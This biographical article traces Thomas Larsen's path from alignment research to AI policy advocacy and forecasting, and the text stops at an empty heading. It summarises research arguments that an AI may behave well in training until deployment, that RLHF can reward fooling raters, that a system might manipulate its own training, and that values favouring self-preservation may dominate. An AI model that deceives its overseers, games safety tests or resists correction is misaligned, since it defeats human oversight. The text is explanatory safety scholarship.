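# Thomas Larsen: from alignment research to AI policy and forecasting

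## Education, SERI MATS and alignment research, 2022–2023

Thomas Larsen is an American researcher and policy advocate who works on the risks of advanced AI. His best-known work is *AI 2027*, a dated, step-by-step story of how AI could overtake human abilities. He wrote it with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He is also the first-named author of its July 2026 successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a way to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Earlier, in 2023, he co-founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington.

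Larsen came to AI policy and forecasting from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers train a modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a neural network until it scores well on some measure, rather than by writing its goals in directly, so they cannot easily tell what goals it has learned. Researchers therefore split the problem in two. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a measure on which a high score corresponds to what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the network to pursue what the measure rewards, rather than something else that happened to earn the same score in training. Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, because people may not get a second chance with a system that can outmanoeuvre them.

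In 2022 much of this research appeared on LessWrong, a public forum where readers criticise posts in the comments and authors often revise them in response. Newcomers could enter alignment research through SERI MATS (now MATS), a training programme that pairs them with experienced mentors. One of the field's oldest employers was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that studies risks from advanced AI and is notably pessimistic about them.

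### From Michigan to Berkeley

Larsen studied computer science and mathematics at the University of Michigan and did his first machine-learning research there, in computer vision, according to the notes to Soroush Pour's podcast interview *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen* (2023). After graduating, he spent the summer of 2022 in SERI MATS under John Wentworth, who studies which kinds of agent tend to emerge from selection processes such as evolution, markets and the training of neural networks. Larsen then did what Pour calls "a stint" as a technical AI safety researcher at MIRI, and by 2023 he had left for policy. In March 2023 he estimated that the shared office he used in Berkeley had more than tripled his rate of learning, which is consistent with the pace of his writing in 2022.

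### The search for the hard part

Wentworth's scholars had to choose a project, and Larsen's group wanted to work directly on the hardest part of alignment. They began by arguing in a shared document about what that part was. In August 2022 they published a cleaned-up version as *The Core of the Alignment Problem is...*, which argues for each of ten answers and lists the assumptions behind it.

Four of the ten concern outer alignment. For example, nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue a goal in the world, even one as clearly defined as "make as much diamond as possible". Developers will probably have to train on a proxy for what they value, and a proxy that matches their values under weak optimization can stop matching them when a very capable system optimizes hard for it. The discussion also covers corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people correct it or switch it off.

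The paper illustrates inner misalignment with a hypothetical robot trained to pick strawberries. The robot does well in training, but it has actually learned to take red things and put them in a shiny metal basket. Outside the training field, it pulls off someone's nose and throws it at a lamppost. The paper's real example is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, and people acquired a desire for sex, which served that end until contraception arrived.

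Their argument about deception starts from the premise that an AI in training can err because either its values or its picture of the world is wrong. Training corrects both, and since each correction brings diminishing returns, the two should improve together. So the AI will probably understand that it is in training before its values are fully right. At that point its best strategy is to behave well until people deploy it, and good behaviour gives training nothing to correct. The argument is weakest on the order of events, because values and knowledge could improve together without the AI learning about the training process first. They list this as one of the assumptions on which the inner-alignment view depends.

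The "sharp left turn" is one of the two answers that fit neither heading. The phrase comes from people around MIRI, and *A central AI alignment problem* uses it for the moment when AI systems start to work very well in domains far beyond their training, but their alignment fails to carry over. *The Core of the Alignment Problem is...* argues that an agent's competence keeps improving because it gets feedback from the world on whether its plans succeed, while it gets no such feedback on whether its goals are the ones people meant.

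The group settled on distribution shift, the problem of getting an AI to keep the right goal in situations unlike its training or under extreme pressure to optimise. On this view, the strawberry robot goes wrong because of distribution shift, and the sharp left turn is an especially severe case of it. The group told readers to value the ten framings more than the conclusion.

One commenter doubted that a good account of corrigibility would take the form of a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The commenter also pointed out that the post used "crux" for any supporting statement, when the word means a claim that would change your mind. An author conceded both points, but maintained that a utility function over whole histories of the universe was general enough to express any solution to outer alignment. Another reader proposed training an AI to have little impact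 on the world. The reply was that someone would first have to define "impact", then give the AI that preference in a form that holds in new situations, and do all this even though almost any goal tends to encourage an AI to seek power.

Larsen also co-wrote a more mathematical post that month, *Broad Basins and Data Compression*, about the landscape of training error, in which each point is one setting of a network's parameters. Near a minimum θ*, the error exceeds its value at θ* by roughly ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*), where the matrix H measures curvature. The volume of the region where this excess stays below a small threshold is proportional to 1/√(det H). A flat, broad basin therefore fills far more of the space than a steep one, which is a reason to expect training to end up there. The post connects the breadth of a basin with data compression. Where training ends up matters for distribution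 shift because many different networks can fit the same training data but behave quite differently on new data.

### The August 2022 overview

Larsen wrote most of his best-known early work during the same summer. He and Eli Lifland, a forecaster and later his colleague at the AI Futures Project, wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) because no good source explained who was doing what in the field. It took about 75 hours, and Larsen wrote roughly 85 per cent of it.

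The overview covers 24 organisations, academic labs and research programmes. A table lists the problem each one works on, its approach and its rough size. The entries summarise the work, often with a guess at the motive behind it, and close with an opinion from Larsen, Lifland or both. In his opinions, Larsen mostly asks whether the approach deals with deception, inner alignment and distribution shift in systems built with deep learning, a test he had just worked out with his MATS group.

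Larsen was critical of most of the larger programmes. OpenAI planned to train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that people rate highly, and then use those models to help solve the rest of alignment. Larsen thought this plan addressed almost only outer alignment and would work only if AI progress was slow near human level. He also thought OpenAI's main effect was to speed up AI. He wrote that Anthropic's work to make a language model helpful, honest and harmless did not address the core problems. He expected the company's interpretability research, which tries to work out what individual parts of a network do, to fail as models grew, but said that one example of a network becoming easier to interpret with size would shift his view. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley wanted AI to remain uncertain about human preferences and so defer to people.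 Larsen replied that the hard part was getting a deep-learning system to try to serve those preferences at all.

Larsen was most enthusiastic about Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem posed by Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Suppose one AI, the predictor, models the world and acts on it. Researchers want a second model, the reporter, to tell them what the predictor believes. If they train the reporter on human answers, it may learn to report what a human would think, because a human is simpler to model than the predictor. A solution would expose deception. Larsen was unsure whether one existed even in theory, and he warned that training the predictor against the reporter would push the predictor towards whatever the reporter misses. He also liked shard theory, a new account of how reward shapes an AI's values, and a plan by Conjecture, a London start-up, to speed up alignment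 research with language models that only predict text and have no goals of their own.

Lifland often agreed with these verdicts while holding a calmer view of the whole, as their numbers show.

| Estimate in the 2022 overview | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AGI | about 70% | about 45% |
| Deep learning will scale to AGI | about 95% | over 80% |
| Median time to AGI | about 10 years | about 25–30 years |
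| AI causes suffering on a vast scale | under 1% | about 5% |

All of these were personal impressions, and the authors warned that many of them would not survive much argument.

An appendix explains what drove Larsen's opinions. He argued that AGI would go well only if many organisations with strong incentives to build it early refrained from doing so. He called whatever would bring this about a "pivotal act", a term from MIRI's circle, and rejected violent versions outright. If people could manage such an act without AI, he thought safety researchers should drop their research and work on that. If they needed an AI's help, they would first have to align it, which would take additional research, computing and engineering, known as the "alignment tax". He thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that this tax would include more than a year of development time. In his view, someone had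 to reduce the extra work to a manageable amount, and the leading developer had to do it, before a less careful developer caused a disaster.

This led Larsen to the argument for delaying AGI that he would soon take into policy. He believed that the alignment field was growing exponentially and that most of its work would happen just before AGI arrived. If the number of researchers doubles every two years, for instance, delaying AGI by two years roughly doubles the total alignment work done before it arrives. This estimate depends on steady growth and on work that many people can do in parallel. Larsen acknowledged in a footnote that if alignment needs one person to think for ten years, ten people cannot do it in one.

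Commenters corrected the overview most heavily on DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which Larsen had admitted knowing little about. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, listed work on eliciting latent knowledge, language-model alignment, human oversight of hard tasks, interpretability, inner alignment and the nature of agency, some of it unpublished, and said that the teams had no unified agenda. Larsen thanked him, linked to the comment from the entry and rewrote part of it. A colleague of Shah's said that the two alignment teams had 20 to 25 full-time staff and estimated the probability of doom at between 10 and 50 per cent, and moved them to the "mixed" column between conceptual and applied work. The overview now includes the staff figure and the "mixed" label.

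David Krueger, then at Cambridge, called the absence of university groups "a pretty glaring oversight". Another reader noticed that the document gave less detail on DeepMind's team, which was many years old, than on the handful of people who had spent a few months on shard theory. The authors added a disclaimer. The criticism was fair, and the document is best read as an overview of the part of the field that engaged with LessWrong.

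The overview also reflects the field as it was in 2022. Larsen last updated it that October, before OpenAI released GPT-4 and when Anthropic had around 35 technical staff. Pour offered his 2023 interview as a more current guide, and other authors published new reviews of the field in November 2023 and December 2024. The overview lists the oversight of an AI's written reasoning as about one person's summer project; leading companies now use it routinely to monitor their models. Larsen placed hope in models that only predict text, and wrote that a GPT-6 trained by reinforcement learning would be much more dangerous than one trained on text prediction alone. But reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of how companies build their strongest systems.

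### Two routes to deception

Larsen wrote about RLHF again in November 2022, in a post on *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, his page for brief notes. He wrote that most discussion of deceptive AI concerned a system with a hidden long-term goal that misleads people now to gain power later, which is a failure of inner alignment. But training can also reward deception directly. If human raters can be fooled, answers that fool them earn high scores, and training strengthens whatever produced those answers. This is a failure of outer alignment, and it can happen even if the model has no hidden goal and no explicit representation of the rater.

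In a small, earlier example of directly rewarded deception, a simulated hand trained with human feedback to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that raters believed it had succeeded. Larsen thought that RLHF, by then the most common alignment method, selected for such behaviour, and that the problem would grow as models' knowledge surpassed that of their raters. He was surprised that so few researchers had looked for cases in language models, and he asked readers to suggest experiments. Better raters would help against directly rewarded deception but would do little about a model that behaves perfectly until its release.

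### General, embedded, stable: any two of three

In March 2023, Larsen briefly described a deeper difficulty involving three properties a mind might have. A mind is general if it can cope with a wide range of tasks and surroundings, embedded if it is part of the world it acts on, and reflectively stable if it would keep its goals after examining itself and gaining the power to rewrite them. Larsen said he could satisfy any two of these properties, but as far as he knew, nobody could describe a mind with all three.

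Embeddedness is the least familiar of the three. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the subject, observes that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player outside the board. A real agent is a physical system whose parts can change, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

Larsen's example of a general and stable mind is a machine that computes the entire future of the world for each action it could take, scores that future with a fixed utility function, and picks the action with the highest expected score. It can handle any environment. It also has no reason to change its goals, since it would judge the change by its current goals and usually find that they would be less well achieved. However, the machine could not exist inside the world it computes, because it would have to compute itself along with everything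 else.

To get an agent that is general and embedded, he would run machine learning or some other local search with enough computation to repeat evolution, until intelligent agents emerged. Evolution has produced such agents once, but they aren't stable, because they have a jumble of drives, many of which they would remove if they could. His examples of something stable and embedded are a sponge and a machine-learning system of the time. Both are embedded because they are physical objects, and stable because they don't reflect on their goals and so don't revise them.

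Larsen supported this observation with examples but did not prove that the three properties exclude one another. The sponge is stable only in a trivial sense. The machine-learning half of that example is also dated. Current models are far more general than those of early 2023 and can discuss their own goals at length, which brings them closer to being both general and embedded and makes their stability an open question.

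In a longer note on inner alignment, Larsen explained the barrier as a mismatch between the inputs of the goal and those of the training signal. In chess, the training signal can be computed from a whole game, so it is a function from complete histories to scores, U: T → ℝ. A goal about the real world has the same form, with T as the set of possible histories of the universe. But the training signal for an AI with such a goal is computed from a limited set of observations O, so it has the form R: O → ℝ. It makes no sense to ask whether R and U are equal, because they take different inputs. One could try to connect them with a model M that maps observations to histories. A commenter noted that many histories fit the same observations, so M would have to return a probability distribution over histories, giving R(o) = E[U(τ)] with τ drawn from M(o). Larsen accepted the correction but thought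 the calculation was impossible in practice.

He argued that training instead leaves behind a set of behavioural patterns. His example was "sugary thing in front of me → pick up the sugary thing and eat it". He has that pattern but does not endorse it, and would delete it if he could redesign himself. An AI able to rewrite itself or build a successor might likewise drop some of the patterns that made it look nice in training.

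Shard theory gives a more hopeful answer. It holds that an AI's values consist of many "shards", learned tendencies that steer it in particular situations. A shard that steers towards paperclips will also steer away from its own removal, since that would mean fewer paperclips, so the AI's values should be stable by default. A commenter sympathetic to this view asked why the discarded patterns should be the ones that matter. People do want to lose their taste for sugar, which is weak and interferes with their other aims, but on reflection they rarely want to lose their altruism, and most teenagers who become nihilists grow out of it.

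Larsen answered that appearing nice may depend on a balance among many shards, which losing even a few could upset. He added that the shards that most favor power and self-preservation would probably come to dominate and would be among the less nice ones. He called both points too "handwavy" to deserve much credence. The commenter then cited a claim that more intelligent people are neither more nor less compassionate than others, and suggested that an AI could learn to avoid whatever would change its values. The exchange did not settle what keeps people's values stable or whether an AI would have it too.

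## The case for buying time and the Center for AI Policy

In his August 2022 overview, Larsen argued that a two-year delay to AGI could double the alignment work that people finish before it arrives. If so, some alignment researchers might do more good by working to delay AGI than by working on alignment itself. Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez drew that conclusion in November 2022, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. A few months earlier, the three had been urging almost every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem. Now they wanted 40 to 60 per cent of alignment researchers to work on buying time. They estimated that about 20 per cent already did.

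In the post, Larsen and his co-authors hoped to buy time mainly by persuading AI companies, and they admitted they had little experience thinking about government. Within a year, Larsen was running an organisation in Washington that tried to buy time through legislation.

### The argument for buying time

Larsen and his coauthors assumed that AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years and that alignment was hard enough for existing approaches to fail. A reader who expects AGI much later, or expects alignment to be easy, has far less reason to change jobs.

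They argued that a year of delay is worth most at the very end. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could go on to improve itself, a safety test reveals that the model is misaligned, and the company stops and warns its rivals. By then there are more alignment researchers than ever, they know what kind of system they have to align, and they have AI assistants. The authors thought it plausible that a year of research with such assistants would be worth five to ten times a year of research in 2022. A company that only stops publishing its methods also slows progress, but much of the time gained comes before the assistants exist and before anyone knows the final design. Either kind of delay helps with work that has to happen in sequence. Larsen had conceded in August that extra researchers could not speed up such work.

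Larsen and his co-authors based their view of who should do this work partly on the belief that a few alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. By their reasoning, a median researcher who bought everyone a year would contribute much more by giving those few extra time than by doing a year of research. They thought that many typical SERI MATS scholars could write a paper demonstrating a known alignment problem in a real system, or organise a good meeting between companies, but could not invent a new research agenda. They wanted anyone with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in alignment research, and thought that 6 to 12 months of trying would often show who those people were. They granted that the hardest ways of buying time might also depend on a few exceptional people.

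The argument also depends on companies slowing down. Larsen and his colleagues thought companies would do so if their leaders and researchers worried about catastrophe and had practical steps to take. One such step was to keep technical advances private. For instance, one change in how Google arranged the layers of its PaLM language model made training about 15 per cent faster, and publication gave that gain to every competitor. Worried companies might also accept a higher alignment tax. If OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI in the next few years, Larsen and his colleagues put only about a 20 per cent chance on the company using each of the safety measures then under discussion.

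Larsen and his co-authors attributed the race between AI companies largely to distrust, with each company fearing that a rival would use AI irresponsibly or fail to align it. They hoped that meetings and shared safety standards would ease both fears. This explanation leaves out profit, which Larsen emphasised a year later when he argued that voluntary standards were too weak.

Larsen thought the strongest objection was that if the more careful companies slow down, a less careful newcomer may reach AGI first. He and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and their closest peers were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors, and they preferred measures that would slow the whole field. They thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a lower chance that a careful developer reaches AGI first in exchange for a better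 chance that somebody finds a solution. They were relying on a guess about the lead, and later that month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew many more companies and investors into the field.

A commenter called Linch objected to the essay under Akash Wasil's cross-post, estimating that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On those numbers, one more alignment researcher adds 1/300 to the year's safety work. Someone who wants to slow capabilities by the same fraction has to cancel out the work of 100 people, so switching makes sense only for somebody who is about 100 times better at buying time than at research. This calculation treats progress as a sum of individual efforts. It would not apply to a safety test that made several companies stop at once, but nobody had yet built such a test.

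A week later, *Ways to buy time* ranked three methods highest: talking to researchers at the leading companies, demonstrating alignment failures in existing models, and holding events that bring company staff and safety researchers together. One or two good teams could run all the events the field needed, while five or more could usefully work on demonstrations. The suggested projects included a test of whether RLHF rewards deception, which Larsen also asked for in his note on the subject that month. Other people could look for flaws in the alignment plans that companies trusted, support the companies' own safety teams, or write safety standards for companies to adopt.

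They warned that clumsy outreach could damage the field's credibility. They also quoted a complaint that safety researchers had distorted their arguments to fit machine-learning papers and left readers more confused about what makes an AI safe. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher who had corrected Larsen's overview, was among the sceptics who commented on the LessWrong version. Another critic said the authors had reinvented the field of AI governance under a new name, without learning what its members already knew.

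### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, Larsen's mentor at SERI MATS, debated the plan with him in a discussion that Wasil moderated and published in January 2023. Wentworth said the post made him picture people running around "spreading the gospel" of AI risk. He compared this with selling hospital software through advertisements in medical magazines, and said a better salesman would find out who makes the purchasing decision at each hospital and talk to that person. He thought 80 per cent of the value lay in identifying which people had to make which decisions.

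Larsen agreed with most of this, but thought good decisions by a company's leaders mattered so much that even indirect ways of encouraging them were worthwhile. He estimated that OpenAI had only about a hundred employees, and thought ideas could travel quickly from engineers to executives. Wentworth accepted that a hundred people were few enough to talk to. He objected to the opportunity cost, comparing Larsen's approach to a novice programmer who spends a week making slow code 0.3 per cent faster without first finding out which part is slow.

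Wasil asked for a concrete case in which an ordinary employee's concern would matter. Larsen imagined an engineer at OpenAI who sees on a graph during a training run that a model is rapidly becoming superhuman. The engineer stops the run and shows the graph to the company's leaders, who alert DeepMind. Both companies stop scaling and use their roughly human-level AIs to solve alignment before the next developer catches up, perhaps six months later. Larsen could not say in advance which decisions would matter, so he wanted everyone at the company to be able to think clearly when they arose.

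Wentworth doubted that anyone could make a large organisation think clearly. He argued that once a company has more than about a hundred people, employees can no longer judge most of their colleagues' work, so managers reward whatever looks valuable. If such a company adopted a safety test, he expected staff to earn praise and promotion for products that passed, and to learn to pass it without making the products safe. Larsen replied that employees would still have good reason to be careful if they all knew that one mistake could kill everyone. But he conceded that gaming would be even worse if several companies relied on the same test, and the post had hoped they would. Larsen also wanted OpenAI to stop publishing capability advances, which Wentworth thought more tractable because outsiders can easily see when a company breaks such a promise.

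Wentworth's last objection was that persuasion can backfire. Elon Musk was one of the first prominent people to take AI risk seriously, and he responded by helping to found OpenAI, which many in the field thought had made matters worse. Wentworth feared that the US government, once alarmed, would race to build AGI before China. Larsen called raising the alarm "a double edged sword". He preferred to work with the companies already building AGI, and would have liked them to merge into one project. A merger would make them able to build AGI sooner, but he thought they would then wait longer before building it.

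Wentworth had also applied his advice to regulation. He recommended finding out who would write the law, which votes would decide it and which officials would enforce it, rather than starting a political movement. Larsen's next organisation took much the same approach.

### A "stop button" in Washington

In spring 2023 Larsen was a guest fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) announced its launch that August, with Larsen as chief executive, the lawyer Jason Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus, who had given feedback on *Ways to buy time*, as chief operating officer. Jimenez had joined as chief of staff by the autumn. CAIP's first funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants. In comments on the fundraising site Manifund, Larsen wrote that its main goal was to pass federal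 legislation and its second was to shift political debate more broadly.

CAIP's founders believed that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that the US government could not yet do so. They wanted to give the government a "stop button for AI". However, in a September 2023 personal essay, *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, Larsen wrote that he was not calling for a pause at that time, and that a pause would help only if governments used it to build institutions that would reduce the risk afterwards.

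He explained how the main proposals would work in a written comment of 18 October 2023 to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. The plan begins with hardware, because advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that are hard to obtain. A federal registry would record where these chips are, who owns them, what they do and how many are in each cluster, so that officials could see who was able to train a frontier model.

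A company would need a licence from a new federal office before developing such a model, and another before deploying it. The office would decide whether the company's safety and security plans were adequate for the expected risks, including misalignment and misuse for weapons. Given Larsen's view of deception, licensing before development matters because a system that behaves well until its release would pass an inspection held only at the end of development.

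CAIP also wanted strict liability for severe harm. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person has to show that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, which gives the developer a financial reason to reduce even risks that no regulator has thought of. But a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it, let alone one that nobody survives. For those cases the draft relied on emergency powers. The federal authority would monitor AI development, report to Congress and the executive branch, and shut down dangerous projects in a clear emergency until safeguards were in place.

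Larsen knew that an American law would not bind other countries. He wanted governments to agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until they had adequate safety techniques, an aim he later returned to in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If a country refused, the United States would use export controls to deny it advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

CAIP said that it was readier to act than other AI policy groups. Many of them were doing research and building influence for later, while CAIP was already drafting legislation and lobbying for it, to use the attention that AI was getting in 2023. Its staff also told policymakers openly that they were motivated by the risk of human extinction. By the autumn, CAIP had revised its announcement to refer to "catastrophic" risks and leave out both extinction and the stop button, although in his October comment Larsen still asked for the power to pause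 projects.

### Where to draw the line

CAIP's draft law would have required a licence for frontier AI, which it defined as any model that met at least one of several criteria. One was a score of 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic and professional subjects. Another was training on more than a trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Others were based on a model's size and the cost of training it.

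When a LessWrong reader asked why the line was set at 70 per cent, Larsen answered that Meta's Llama 2, the best openly available model, scored 68.9 per cent. He saw little point in regulating anything weaker, since people could use Llama 2 instead, but somebody might be able to develop a better model into something dangerous. He thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe, but he wanted the government's authority to begin well before one could. He also worried that if the world ever halted AI development, people could still reach AGI by building on the best open model, so he did not want that model to keep improving.

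This reasoning explains why the threshold should not be lower than 68.9 per cent. It is a much weaker argument for setting the threshold at 70, because it relies on what people could download in August 2023 rather than on any sign of danger. Larsen accepted that newer open models would probably appear before a law passed, and that the threshold could then rise.

Critics said the threshold was already far too low. Dozens of modified versions of Llama 2 scored above 70, and the model behind the free version of ChatGPT scored about the same. The trillion-token criterion covered all of Llama 2, the larger versions of the original Llama and nearly every notable open language model of the previous six months, including Falcon and MPT. One critic counted 3,276 models under the name "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and expected that hobbyists who make images with AI would soon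 need government approval too. Another argued that an agency with thousands of harmless models to review would either obstruct everyone, until Congress abolished it, or approve everything without reviewing it.

A deeper problem was that any fixed threshold goes out of date. One commenter calculated that if better algorithms double what developers can do with the same computation each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in ten years will match a 10²⁷ run today, since 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The commenter concluded that a threshold has to fall every year to remain safe, and so will eventually affect most people who work with generative AI. Others proposed regulating only models that cost more than $10 million to train, or only organisations that spend more than $100 million on computing. One suggested that an agency set the threshold each year as a percentage of the best current performance.

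Larsen dropped the data criterion and promised to exempt open models already released. He pointed to a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly harmless, and said that CAIP planned a tiered system in which developers in the lower tiers would have to report their models but would not need a licence. He maintained that the definition had to be broad because nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before training it. In his view, the definition determined which models the regulator had authority over, and the regulator would restrict only some of them.

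The angriest exchange was over whether CAIP had been honest in saying that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. Larsen defended the claim by pointing to image classifiers, self-driving cars, weather forecasting and other uses of small systems. He changed the text to say that the rules would currently cover only a few companies "and people working with their models". Critics replied that those people included thousands of researchers and hobbyists, and that Llama 2's most popular version alone had over 500,000 downloads. One called the original claim a lie. Another thought it was an honest mistake, and a third replied that an organisation lobbying for AI rules should have done its research first. The criticism of the draft was largely right, as the dropped criterion shows. Another reader gave Larsen credit for publishing exact numbers and then correcting them.

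One commenter asked about the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take a risky step on their own, the most optimistic is likely to take it, even if most others think it harmful. Larsen said he had spoken to many people in AI governance before the launch, partly because of this worry, and that some senior people were pessimistic about the project. CAIP might clash with other groups' efforts, make political blunders or turn AI into a partisan issue. He accepted that it could do harm, and said he was taking advice from people with experience in Washington.

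### Larsen's departure, the model bills and the closure

Larsen was still executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) when he wrote to the advisory committee on 18 October 2023. By 14 December, when Pour released his interview, he was director of strategy. Congress sent the annual defence bill to the president that day, and Green-Lowe responded in a statement as CAIP's executive director. Larsen therefore gave up the leadership during those eight weeks but stayed at CAIP for a time. In April 2025 the blog Astral Codex Ten called him CAIP's former executive director, according to an index of the blog, *Thomas Larsen*. CAIP's profile of him also lists contract work for OpenAI and work on standards for frontier AI development, but gives no dates. Neither he nor CAIP appears to have publicly explained his departure.

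CAIP published its first full model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act*, on 11 March 2024. Larsen had already stepped down as executive director by then but may still have been on the staff. A model bill is a draft that members of Congress can adopt or adapt. CAIP presented this one alongside a 284-page action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI and said the bill corresponded to one part of that plan. In the formal release on 9 April, Green-Lowe argued that private companies lacked the right incentives to deal with the risk fully.

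The bill kept the main parts of the 2023 proposals. A new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration would issue permits, monitor hardware and hold emergency powers. The drafters added criminal penalties and whistleblower protections. They also wrote a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into parts of the definition of frontier AI, which revived the complaint about fixed thresholds. A critic pointed out that such laws usually leave these details to officials, who can update them as technology changes. Larsen himself criticized compute thresholds later in 2024, as part of his forecasting work.

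CAIP published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act, on 29 April 2025, with a cost estimate and a section-by-section explanation. The bill would base permits on independent private audits, which would relieve the new federal office of some technical work. In its press release, CAIP presented the bill as a way to reduce catastrophic risk while innovation continued. CAIP had been short of money since its launch, when it estimated that each additional full-time employee would cost about $150,000. It stopped working with Congress in May 2025 and then ceased most of its operations for lack of funds, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Policy*.

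## Forecasting at the AI Futures Project and AI 2027

After stepping down as leader of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), Larsen turned to forecasting. His public writing in 2024 began with a problem he had already met in Washington, that of deciding in advance which AI models need close attention. Critics of CAIP's draft law had pointed out that better algorithms make any fixed threshold obsolete. AI companies tried to account for this with "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by a factor for better algorithms. In May 2024 Larsen argued that the idea was too vague to use. He credited the argument mainly to conversations with Eli Lifland, his co-author on the 2022 overview.

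### The case against effective compute

Suppose an old training method needs C_old(L) operations to bring a model's error down to L, and a new method needs C_new(L). The new method's multiplier is m(L) = C_old(L)/C_new(L). It stays the same at every scale only if both methods improve at the same rate as computation grows, and often they don't. Larsen's example was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, to the transformers behind current language models. If LSTMs stop improving at some level of error, they would need a vast amount of computation to match a transformer that does slightly better. The multiplier could reach a million even if the two models have similar abilities.

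The multiplier also changes with the benchmark. People often use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't improve its perplexity, but can make it much better at real tasks.

Larsen complained that the companies' safety policies relied on effective compute without defining it precisely. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques, but did not specify which techniques formed the baseline, at what scale to compare them, or how to count improvements made after the main training. OpenAI promised to run its safety tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, but did not define the term.

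He proposed that companies watch a benchmark that is cheap to run, such as MMLU, and carry out their full safety tests after every gain of, for example, 5 per cent. A company could evade this by making its model do badly on the benchmark. Larsen took that objection seriously, but thought a company could evade an effective compute threshold in the same way, by holding down its score on the underlying benchmark and then claiming that it had not scaled up.

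That answer is not an argument against simply counting operations, which is harder to fake, and a reader asked why regulators shouldn't do that. Larsen replied that after a big algorithmic advance, two models trained with the same number of operations could differ widely in ability. He also repeated his point from the CAIP dispute that abilities are unpredictable, and added that dangerous ones might appear within a fourfold increase in computation. His own trigger is also outdated, because models now score so close to the top of MMLU that another 5 per cent gain is hardly possible. Companies would have to keep replacing the benchmark.

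Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested forbidding companies to train models beyond a certain perplexity. In *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen later called this potentially incomplete and gameable, but still thought it would be good compared with having no limit. He also worried about an overhang, a growing gap between the models companies could train and those they had trained. If companies kept improving their algorithms under the cap, they could jump ahead once it was lifted. He would have favoured the rule much more if it had also moved computing power away from research and delayed companies' internal use of new models.

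In August 2024 Larsen also criticised Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and follow them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month.

### How long governments would have

Larsen had already argued on LessWrong that AI's abilities could outrun human control in a "sharp left turn", and that this required much less than a critic of the idea thought. The critic thought developers would have to build a system with its own goals, give it vastly more power to optimise than the training process has, and then leave it unsupervised. Larsen argued that a system that learns by thinking can pick up knowledge far faster than training adjusts it, so training may correct it too late. The system might also manipulate its own training so that the corrections have no effect.

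In September 2024 he proposed a new way to measure takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. He suggested measuring the time between governments waking up to AI and AI systems being able to take over. Most definitions start from a level of technical ability, but his starts from a political event, so the same technical progress could give a long or a short takeoff depending on when officials notice it. This measure is more useful to someone who wants governments to intervene, but it is harder to forecast because it depends on politics as well as technology.

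### The AI Futures Project

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post that predicted the next five years of AI. Many of its predictions came true, and OpenAI hired him. He left the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo directs the project, and Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, worked on chip production, and Jonas Vollmer ran operations.

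Larsen was on the AI Futures Project team by April 2025, but the project has not published the date he joined. It still listed him as a researcher in February 2026, working on scenarios and on "the goals and real-world impacts of AI agents". By December 2026 he and Lifland were both research leads. The project is a charity and gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor.

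In later notes, Larsen hypothesized that an AI's goals depend mostly on whichever part of training gave it its abilities. He observed that making a pupil write "I won't do X" a hundred times rarely changes the pupil, while a child raised in a Catholic home, school and church often stays Catholic. He thought current alignment training was closest to a single high school ethics class, because companies spend most of training on predicting text and on coding and math problems.

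A commenter doubted that good feedback throughout training would be enough. An AI never faces a choice about human control while learning to write code, so even perfect scoring of its code would not teach it to care about that control. The commenter also pointed out that narrow training sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more widely than Larsen's comparison with the ethics class implies.

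### How the team made *AI 2027*

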